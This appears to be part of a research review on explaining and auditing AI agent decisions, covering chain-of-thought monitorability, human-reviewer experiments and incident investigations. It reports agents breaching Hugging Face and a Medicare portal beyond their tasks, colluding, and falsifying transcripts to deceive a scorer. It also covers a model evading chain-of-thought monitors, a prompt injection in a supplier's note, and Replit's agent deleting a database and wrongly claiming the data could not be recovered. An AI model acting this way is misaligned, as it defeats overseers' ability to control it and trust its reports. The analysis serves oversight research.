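The argument for relying on chains of thought is strongest for hard tasks. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next token. If a task takes more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text contains information that it uses. A model can compare 588 with 600 without writing anything down, but it may need to write out the steps to work out an average income from two years of irregular payments, and that chain of thought probably contains the figures the agent used. On this view, the chain of thought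 is least dependable for simple decisions like the loan refusal.

But a model that needs to write down its arithmetic may not need to write down why it chose one action over another. The agent could set out every payment correctly and still let the postcode decide a borderline case without saying so. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) states the general objection in its title. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) treats the links from computation to text, from text to action and from action to monitor as separate, each with its own limits. A good score on one link does not show that the others are reliable.

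Developers' own reports have made the question more pressing. Mayne and colleagues note that in its 2025 model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic wrote that it had no viable dedicated tests of reasoning faithfulness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it wrote there. Forkast reports control scores of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra.

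OpenAI tested Astra under ordinary conditions and with deliberate pressure to evade monitoring. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the model's system card, quotes OpenAI as saying that monitorability fell in its standard tests too. Under pressure, Astra could sometimes escape detection. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hid coded reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the argument about hard tasks, but the risk would still apply to decisions as simple as the loan refusal.

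A model can be harder to monitor without behaving worse. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. OpenAI was testing its own model, but it has little reason to exaggerate how hard that model is to monitor.

The trend may continue for technical reasons. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern over Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. This lets the model do more computation before it writes anything, so it depends less on writing out its intermediate steps. Several experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel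 Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard on monitorability.

### What an auditor can use a self-report for

The evidence supports using a self-report as a lead. If the loan agent mentions the missing income records, the bank knows what to change first when it reruns the decision. A wrong lead wastes only a few runs if the bank also tests causes the agent did not mention.

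Silence is much weaker evidence. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that the postcode contributed to the refusal. Suppose also that the agent would mention the postcode with probability $m$ if it had contributed, and never otherwise. If the agent does not mention it, the chance becomes

$$P(\text{postcode mattered} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.2(1-m)}{0.2(1-m)+0.8}$$

The chance falls only to 16% if $m$ is 25%, the rate Chen and colleagues found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and to 6% if $m$ is 75%, close to Young's figure for R1. The auditor doesn't know which rate applies to this agent and this kind of influence, so they still need to test whether the postcode affected the decision.

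A chain of thought can also serve as a record of stated intent, if the system logged it before the agent acted. An auditor can then compare it with the logged actions, as Chaduvula and colleagues recommend. *Mind the GAP* (2026) uses this comparison to find runs in which a model's reasoning mentions a risk and the model makes a forbidden tool call anyway. If the loan agent wrote "income records missing, try again" and then asked for approval without trying again, the bank has found a fault whether or not the sentence reflects the agent's internal computation. An answer written after a complaint cannot serve as a record of intent, because it did not exist when the agent acted.

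Neither kind of self-report proves what caused a decision. Favourable results such as those of Mayne and colleagues are averages over thousands of cases, but the applicant is entitled to the reasons for one. If the bank copied "the score is too low" from the chain of thought into its letter, the agent could have written that sentence even if it had used the postcode rule. For a single response, Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation, with 5 to 15 edited prompts, at one or two dollars. Repeating a whole agent run costs more, but the bank can use the agent's explanation to decide what to check first.

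## Do explanations help the people who receive them? Experiments with people

Suppose the bank has rerun the loan decision and knows that the low score was the main cause of the refusal. It can now explain the refusal correctly, but the explanation may still be of little use to the employee who approves refusals, an auditor or the applicant. Researchers measure usefulness by whether readers can predict what the agent will do next or only feel that they understand it, whether they trust it when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong, whether they catch its errors, and whether they can contest a decision. An explanation that improves one of these outcomes can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

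### Predicting an agent and feeling that one understands it

Many of the experiments concern reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error what earns the most reward. Heinrich, Keshavarzi and Arslan (2026), in *Explain Decisions, Not Just Predictions!*, compared descriptive, generative and causal explanations of such agents. In tests without human participants, they found problems with the faithfulness of the causal explanations. When they then tested the explanations with people, how useful participants found each kind depended on whether they had to predict the agent's behaviour or understand it.

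These results apply only partly to agents built on language models. A reinforcement-learning agent typically chooses from a fixed list of actions using a fixed set of variables, so researchers can calculate what it would do in similar situations. The loan agent reads free text, writes its own tool calls, and can also write reasons for what it does. A ranking of explanation methods from one kind of agent may therefore not hold for the other. The gap between predicting and understanding seems more likely to carry over, because it depends largely on the reader.

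*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) tested understanding more directly by asking people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. Participants' ratings of how easy the task was and how well they understood the explanations did not track their accuracy. At every level of self-rating, accuracy differed by about 20% between two of the explanation methods. For one method, however, participants' confidence in each answer was a good indicator of whether it was right.

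This is a problem for a field that relies heavily on ratings. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation* (2025) criticises research on explaining reinforcement-learning agents for routinely leaving people out, and for often measuring only their opinions when it includes them. *CausalXRL* (2026), for example, examined whether understanding an agent better leads game experts to trust it more, but more trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it. Human raters favoured the trace-based accounts of Vineis and colleagues, but their ratings don't show that the accounts helped readers make better decisions.

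Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a chain of thought influence later ones. They took 30 chains of thought about simple maths problems, removed one sentence at a time and checked whether the model then wrote a different later sentence. Eighty participants with university degrees each answered 50 questions in which they chose which of four sentences had affected a later one. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Neither taking longer nor having a scientific background improved accuracy. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

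One problem was about James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters", which a reader would naturally trace to an earlier sentence that gave the distance. The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without that sentence the model wrote something else next. The model did not need the earlier sentence that gave the distance, because it could still find the distance in the problem.

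The test therefore concerns what changes the model's next sentence, and that sentence may have no effect on the final answer, so the result is compatible with Hong and Roth's finding that self-explanations help people predict a model's answers. A bank employee might learn from the agent's explanation how it will probably treat the next applicant, but be unable to tell which sentence in its chain of thought led to the refusal.

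### Catching errors before the agent acts

The employee who approves refusals has the more specific task of stopping the agent when it is about to do something wrong. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied such approvals in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's note and copies raw invoice data into a file, then asks for permission to send it. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so only the earlier steps reveal the problem.

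Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
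| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last screen added no new facts but connected the existing ones with sentences such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." After adjustment, this screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

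Participants with the full log took about 40 seconds, as the bank employee did, so that can be enough time to read a short record. But they still approved almost a third of the unsafe requests. An employee who saw only "Refuse this application?" would be in a worse position, however long she took.

The consequence statements in this experiment were correct. The program meant to supply them detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong statement could itself cause automation bias, and they have not yet tested whether reviewers would notice one.

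Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, also tried to make a trace easier to check. Their agent, Magentic-UI, answers questions by operating a web browser. Their new screen listed the requirements an answer had to meet and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Twelve employees of a large technology firm judged four answers with this screen and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

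Accuracy rose from 72.9% with the old screen to 77.1% with the new one, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with both screens, so the gain came entirely from accepting more correct answers. They caught errors faster with the new screen, in an average of 230 seconds against 271, though with so few people this could be chance. They were also more confident when they missed an error with the new screen, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale against 3.6 with the old one.

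The ticks next to the requirements may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers added them by hand, ticking every requirement that the trace recorded as met, even if the agent hadn't met it. An explanation can pass the agent's mistake on to the reviewer because it matches the trace exactly.

### Explanations that persuade without informing

In an earlier study with 12 participants, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared summaries of an agent's run. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of requirements and assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between designs. Several participants who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, which helps to explain the difference.

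A flowchart of the loan agent's steps would look reasonable too, even if the score belonged to someone else or the agent had acted on the postcode.

Omissions in an explanation are particularly hard for readers to notice. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 crowd workers an AI model's moral judgment of a scene and its reasoning. The researchers had inserted errors into some of the reasoning. Participants flagged an error in 69.0% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those with an omission. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound explanations, so they probably noticed fewer than 39.4% of the omissions.

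Participants' trust depended much more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on how good the reasoning was. With confident wording, their odds of flagging an error fell by about 40%, but their reported trust hardly changed. A survey that measured only trust would have missed this effect.

Moral judgments about pictures differ greatly from loan decisions, and nobody in this experiment had a trace to consult. But a letter that cites only the score omits the missing income records in the same way, and gives the reader no reason to look for them. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common error in the unaltered reasoning of six models.

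Other features can persuade in a similar way. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments in which explanations made people rely more on AI advice without improving their decisions, and citations increased trust even when the sources gave weak support. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers may treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, but a plan to check the applicant's income is not evidence that the check succeeded.

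### Whether applicants can use the reasons they get

None of these experiments tested whether an explanation helped somebody affected by a decision to contest it. The results for reviewers are a poor substitute. An applicant usually has only a letter, which should make errors in the run harder for her to find, but she knows things about herself that a reviewer does not. If she learns from the letter that the bank had no income records, she can send her payslips. If the letter includes the score, she can ask the credit agency whether the data behind it are hers.

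The letter is therefore more useful to her if it includes facts she can check. A letter that mentions only the policy's minimum gives her less to check than one that also mentions the failed query. She could not tell from either letter that the agent had used the postcode rule, because she cannot compare her case with her neighbour's.

A good experiment would give people different letters about decisions, some of which were wrong in ways the researchers knew. It would then count how many people complained, both among those with valid grounds and among those without. The second count is needed because a letter that led everybody to complain would not have helped anyone judge their own case. Hossain and colleagues recorded approvals of legitimate requests for the same reason. A very persuasive letter might instead discourage people with valid grounds from complaining, as Wasserman Rozen and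 colleagues fear. The experiments on over-reliance make this fear plausible, but they do not measure how often it would happen.

### From a laboratory session to hundreds of approvals a day

The participants in these experiments were not professional auditors or bank supervisors either, and none approved an agent's decisions for a living. The 36 programmers who supervised a coding agent in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) came closest to doing their own kind of work. In some tasks the agent's code was correct, in some it visibly failed a test, and in others it passed the test but contained a hidden defect. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the test covered only basic functions.

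Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they did not fix it. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Advanced programmers did better than beginners, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A bank might therefore do better with reviewers who know lending than with reviewers who have used agents a lot.

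Seeing the agent fail seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These groups are small and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, although the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. If the effect is real, a reviewer whose agent is usually right may no longer be careful when it makes a mistake, because she may have seen hundreds of correct proposals since the last one.

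When errors are rarer, a larger share of an equally skilled reviewer's objections will also be mistaken. Suppose a bank employee reviews 300 proposed refusals a day, three of which are wrong. If she did as well as participants with the best screen in the approval experiment, she would stop two or perhaps all three of the wrong refusals. But she would also reject about 42 of the 297 sound proposals, so roughly 95% of her objections would be mistaken. At 33 seconds each, the reviews would take nearly three hours. She would soon learn that her objections were usually wrong and would probably start to object less often, so she would miss more of the real errors. Participants who judge 12 requests in 20 minutes, half of them unsafe, don't have the opportunity to form this habit.

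Reports from people who use agents at work suggest that many do not review everything. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of surveyed software practitioners said they reviewed an agent's changes step by step. Several interviewees skipped the reasoning on the screen or gave up on it because there was too much. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who described using spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full reviews. Watching an agent live is also difficult. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and they often missed actions because the screen changed too fast.

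Better timing might reduce some of the work. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that asking for confirmation at intermediate points, rather than only at the end, shortened tasks by 13.54%, and 81% of the 48 participants preferred it. The loan agent could ask for help when the income query fails, before it proposes a refusal. The employee would then have a specific problem to solve, but she would be interrupted more often.

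A laboratory session leaves out other pressures on a professional reviewer, such as hourly case targets or a manager who dislikes delays. It also leaves out what she learns over months about how a normal application looks, which could make her better than any of these participants. Planting wrong proposals in her queue would help the bank find out how well she reviews, if it compared how many she catches at the start of the day, at the end, and after a long run of correct proposals. If vigilance fades as quickly as it seemed to among the programmers, planting one error a month would measure her attention but do little to maintain it.

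## What deployed agents disclose and what investigators could reconstruct

In most experiments on reviewers, the researchers prepared the trace or explanation in advance. To explain a real agent's decision, someone first has to find out whether a usable record exists and who may see it. Surveys of products and firms cover what companies say they have. Incidents are a harder test, because investigators have to work with whatever records were kept.

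### What developers publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. Twelve are chat applications with tools, five operate a web browser or a device, and 13 are platforms on which businesses build agents. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, or 1,350 in all, and found nothing for 227. Gaps were most common on safety, where 135 of 240 entries were empty.

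These counts bear most directly on explanation:

| What the public documents show | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Detailed record of actions, with visible chain of thought | 10 |
| Summarised reasoning, without a detailed record of tool calls | 6 |
| No monitoring of usage, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A safety document about the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
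| No results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |
| No stated default practice of telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 21 |

Summarised reasoning without the tool calls is the least useful of these for explaining a decision, because the user gets a self-report but not the record she would need to check it.

The counts measure only what developers disclose, and more may exist. Staufer and colleagues wrote "none found" when they found no public information about a feature and "none" only when they could confirm it was absent. For many of the business platforms, they could not tell whether customers can monitor individual runs. A platform might log every tool call but describe the log only in documents for paying customers. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive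 comments.

A trace on the screen may also be less useful than it seems. The researchers read documents and tried some of the interfaces but did not test whether the traces were complete. A customer who watched an agent work in March may be unable to retrieve the same steps in September.

With HubSpot's Breeze, one of the business platforms, the evidence can be split between companies. HubSpot supplies the platform, its customers configure the agents, and OpenAI supplies the models. Staufer and colleagues point out that the platform provider cannot foresee every use and that the customer cannot inspect the model. Breeze agents need approval for their actions by default, but an agent that starts automatically when data change can run without it. If a bank built its loan agent this way, explaining the refusal would require both the bank's knowledge of its own lending policy and HubSpot's knowledge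 of how the platform had assembled the prompt.

Outsiders who deal with an agent often cannot tell whose it is. Seven of the 30 agents publish stable identifiers that a website can check, while six present themselves as ordinary browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where they came from.

The Index leaves out agents that companies use only internally and agents built for a single field, so a bank's own loan agent would not be included. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey et al., 2025), also found much more information about capabilities than about safety, but it covered more systems in less depth, so comparing the two editions is a poor way to measure change over time.

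### What firms say about the AI they use

Surveys of firms can cover some systems that no public index can. *Measuring Agents in Production*, a study from late 2025, surveyed 306 practitioners and conducted 20 interview-based case studies. It found that 68% of production agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and that 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate their work. The loan agent's six actions are therefore not unusually few. A person can read a ten-step run in full, which is encouraging for functional explanation, but neither figure shows how many firms keep records of their agents' runs.

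When the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms in 2024, 46% said they only partially understood the AI technologies they used, and 34% said they understood them completely. The regulators linked partial understanding largely to models that firms had bought from others.

The survey covered AI of all kinds, most of it simpler than an agent. Firms assessed their own understanding, and nobody tested it by asking them to explain a particular decision and then checking the explanation. A firm that claims complete understanding of a scorecard may be right, but one that claims it of a language model may mean only that its staff know what the system is for, what data it receives and how it performed in tests.

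### The Hugging Face incident: two halves of a record

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given each agent a task from ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit known software flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. Most ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, without some of the safeguards in OpenAI's products.

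OpenAI's technical report on the incident and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) both came out on 26 August. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its employees wrote the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

Hugging Face had published a disclosure on 16 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model powered it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it reported the intrusion to the police without knowing whom to accuse, and OpenAI came forward five days later. In Nian and colleagues' terms, Hugging Face could recover the actions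 but not the responsible party.

The two companies had to compare records to fill that gap. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

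### How long detection took

OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. The agents communicated by leaving messages on a server that was meant only to supply them with software packages. An agent first left a message there on 12 May. OpenAI's report gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The report describes no response |
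| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym test whose agents used the server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the server | OpenAI replaced the server and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own infrastructure | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
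| 20 July | Responders found the link to Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face and began containment |

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after they first extracted data from its servers. OpenAI's alert came eight days after the first extraction and concerned a different set of actions. Without those later actions, the link might have taken longer to find.

The entry for 27 June matters most for explainability because it shows that an explanation has little effect unless it reaches someone who can and does act on it. The responders already had a fair functional explanation, since they knew which test the agents belonged to and how the agents were misusing the server, but the test continued. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the message board or its significance in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks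 before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim may be true, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for, and METR did not check it.

### What the outside investigators could see

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and interviewed nine researchers. OpenAI gave the team a copy of the main message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. It also supplied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, including their chains of thought. The team took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

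The first set of transcripts was much smaller. OpenAI had chosen about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, which over-represents agents that took part. After METR pointed out that its data were incomplete, OpenAI added a second set containing all ExploitGym transcripts from the period that mentioned the board's location. The two sets overlapped.

METR then tested how complete the records were by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its sample were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of that activity. Most transcripts had small gaps, partly because the agents' virtual computers had been reset. Investigators could run the same check on any agent whose actions are also recorded in a second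 system. For example, a bank could draw 100 refusal letters from its outgoing mail and look for the agent run that produced each one.

The transcripts included approximate times for the start and end of each run but not for the actions in between. METR had to estimate those times, and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. A timestamp on every log entry would have made the estimates unnecessary.

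OpenAI also set limits on the inquiry. It chose the dates and agreed on seven questions with METR. The inquiry did not cover whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour or how well OpenAI had investigated. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages from chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so METR paraphrased others. METR says that any other removals important to its conclusions are noted in the report.

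METR also acknowledges that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced its judgment during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to the records would not have to weigh criticism against future access.

### Actions established, motives inferred

The two reports provide strong evidence of what the agents did. OpenAI found that agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face's own logs provide a separate check on part of this account because the agents acted on its servers.

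Each agent also had clear instructions to use only the specified flaw. METR found many chains of thought in which agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One agent wrote that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

Why they attacked Hugging Face in particular is less certain. OpenAI describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several motives:

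| Motive in the chain of thought | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the first two motives, so the reports differ mainly over which one mattered more. When the model had to assign each agent a single main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or other runs for about 30. METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

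Public accounts had already changed by then. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. It also quoted a Hugging Face employee who had concluded from the company's own investigation that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a later edit softened a public account's wording about answer keys. He does not consider such corrections a failure if they are dated, because readers can then see what an organisation knew and when.

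The agents were interested in the scorer because of a mistaken belief. They had worked out how to produce the "flag", the piece of data that counts as proof of success, without using the specified flaw. A paper about ExploitGym had led them to believe that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained that way. According to METR, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flag. The chains of thought revealed the agents' mistaken belief, and an investigator who had only the instructions, permissions and tool calls might have found the attack baffling.

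They do not establish that the belief caused the attack. Testing this would require rerunning the same agents and telling some of them that nobody would read their transcripts. If METR is right about the main motive, far fewer of those agents should turn to Hugging Face. METR could not run this test because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. Making a dangerous model inaccessible is reasonable, but it also removes the best means of explaining what the model did.

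In a related experiment, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym tests. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and harness OpenAI uses in its products, which supports the view that the test setup contributed to the attack. But OpenAI changed the instructions and harness together, so the experiment does not show which of them mattered. It also does not establish the model's motive.

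OpenAI's figures on task difficulty point to another cause without relying on what the agents wrote. No model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. This fits METR's view that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. However, agents with hard tasks may also have worked for longer, and OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the board, so the figures cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of time.

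### Traces that the agents had altered

An explanation that matches the trace can still be wrong if the trace is inaccurate. Because the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, some looked for ways to falsify the record. METR found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its sample, that the recorded tool call was not the one that ran. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests. It could not rule out subtler ones, and its automatic search had missed some cases the team already knew about.

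OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, but METR writes that agents altered outputs in the transcripts it was given. They may be describing different logs. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and was not asked to confirm its claims, so neither document resolves the discrepancy.

A hash chain would not have helped, because these entries were false when they were written. The harness has to record tool calls from somewhere the agent cannot reach, and an investigator needs a second source, such as the logs of the system that received the call. In the loan case, the credit agency's log would show whether anyone had requested the applicant's score.

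METR also had trouble reading so much material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the team delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents produced more than a thousand pages and made errors that the team did not catch for some time. In one case, an agent involved in the attack had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, but the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked for a second review, the reviewing agent replied that the first analysis might have *overstated* the concern.

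METR saw no specific sign that the analysing agents had lied, but is not confident it would have noticed. This weakens one of its more reassuring findings, that agents tried to deceive the automatic scorer but rarely reasoned about hiding from people. OpenAI reported a similar finding, also with the help of automated reviews.

### The Medicare portal: 83 days from access to notice

In June 2026, another OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. It gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

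| Date in 2026, Australian Eastern Standard Time | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after a review of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team finds the email | 84 |
| 14 September | The team starts to check the claim | 87 |

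The government dates the access to 18 June, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The dates probably differ because of time zones, since the agent entered the portal early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

OpenAI did not notice the access when it happened. After the Hugging Face incident, it began a wide search for similar behaviour and found the run among billions of others. The search worked only because the company still had the records. If it had deleted transcripts after 30 days, as a strict data minimisation policy might require, the record of the run would have been gone before the search began.

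The 29 days between the internal note and the email have a different cause. OpenAI told reporters that it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was necessary, because a false alarm would waste the agency's time, but OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning while it checked. It sent the email to an address meant for tips from the public, where it went unread for about 36 hours. The prime minister's office and several security bodies did not learn of the incident until nine days after the email.

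The email gave a useful functional account. The agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. That statement depends on how complete OpenAI's own records were, but it is better supported by the fact that the portal does not hold information about individual patients.

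The deputy prime minister said that the agent hacked the portal after being refused certain information. That order of events makes it plausible that the refusal was the reason, and it matches what the Hugging Face agents did when they could not finish their tasks by permitted means. A rerun in which the portal supplied the data would help test this explanation, but nobody has published one. The government began its own forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber intelligence agency. Investigators could compare the portal's logs with OpenAI's account.

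### What Replit's agent said about recovery

In a smaller incident in July 2025, a user checked an agent's own account of what it had done. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a programming platform. The agent deleted his production database although he had told it to make no further changes. It then told him that the platform's rollback function could not restore the data. Lemkin tried the function anyway and recovered the data.

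The agent correctly admitted deleting the data but wrongly said the data could not be recovered. Recovery depended on how Replit stored its backups, and no public evidence shows that the agent had checked. A reader who believed the claim about recovery because the agent was so candid about the deletion would have given up on data that still existed.

The agent also said that it had panicked. Experiments on self-reports give little reason to accept this as the cause, and the public evidence, mostly Lemkin's posts and screenshots, offers no way to test it. But Lemkin could test the agent's claim about recovery himself by pressing a button. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the platform would separate development and production databases, a change that does not depend on knowing why the agent acted as it did.

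### Ordinary decisions about people

There appears to be no published case in which outsiders used an AI agent's execution trace to reconstruct an ordinary decision, such as a refused loan or a rejected job application. The closest well-known dispute, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), involved a simpler system, a chatbot that wrongly told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline refused the refund, but a tribunal in British Columbia held it responsible for the chatbot's statement and ordered it to pay.

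Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the conversation. The screenshot and the airline's published policy were enough to show that the chatbot's advice was wrong, so the tribunal did not need information about the nature of the chatbot, which it noted the airline had not provided. A loan applicant who sees only the refusal letter has no comparable record to keep.

### Noticed incidents and private records

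Some incidents are much easier to notice than others. The agents on OpenAI's message board caused an outage, and Hugging Face had a security team that saw the intrusion. The Medicare access caused no such disruption, and OpenAI found it only after another incident had prompted a search. The number of known cases therefore depends on how hard companies look as well as on how often agents misbehave. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log incidents systematically, with independent researchers investigating or at least reviewing the most serious.

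The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents also happened during internal tests with fewer safeguards than commercial products have. They are good evidence of what investigators can learn from an agent's records, but not much help in estimating how often a bank's agent would exceed its permissions. The records may have been unusually detailed, because OpenAI could read the raw chains of thought of its own models. A bank that pays for a hosted model may receive only a summary of them, or nothing.

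Most of the evidence stayed with the company under investigation. OpenAI decided which outsiders could see the transcripts, for how long and what they could quote. Hugging Face and the Australian government at least had their own logs. When a bank's agent wrongly refuses a loan, no server fails and no other company's security team investigates. The credit agency's log would show an ordinary request for a score. The bank holds all other records of the run and may have no reason to open them unless the applicant complains.
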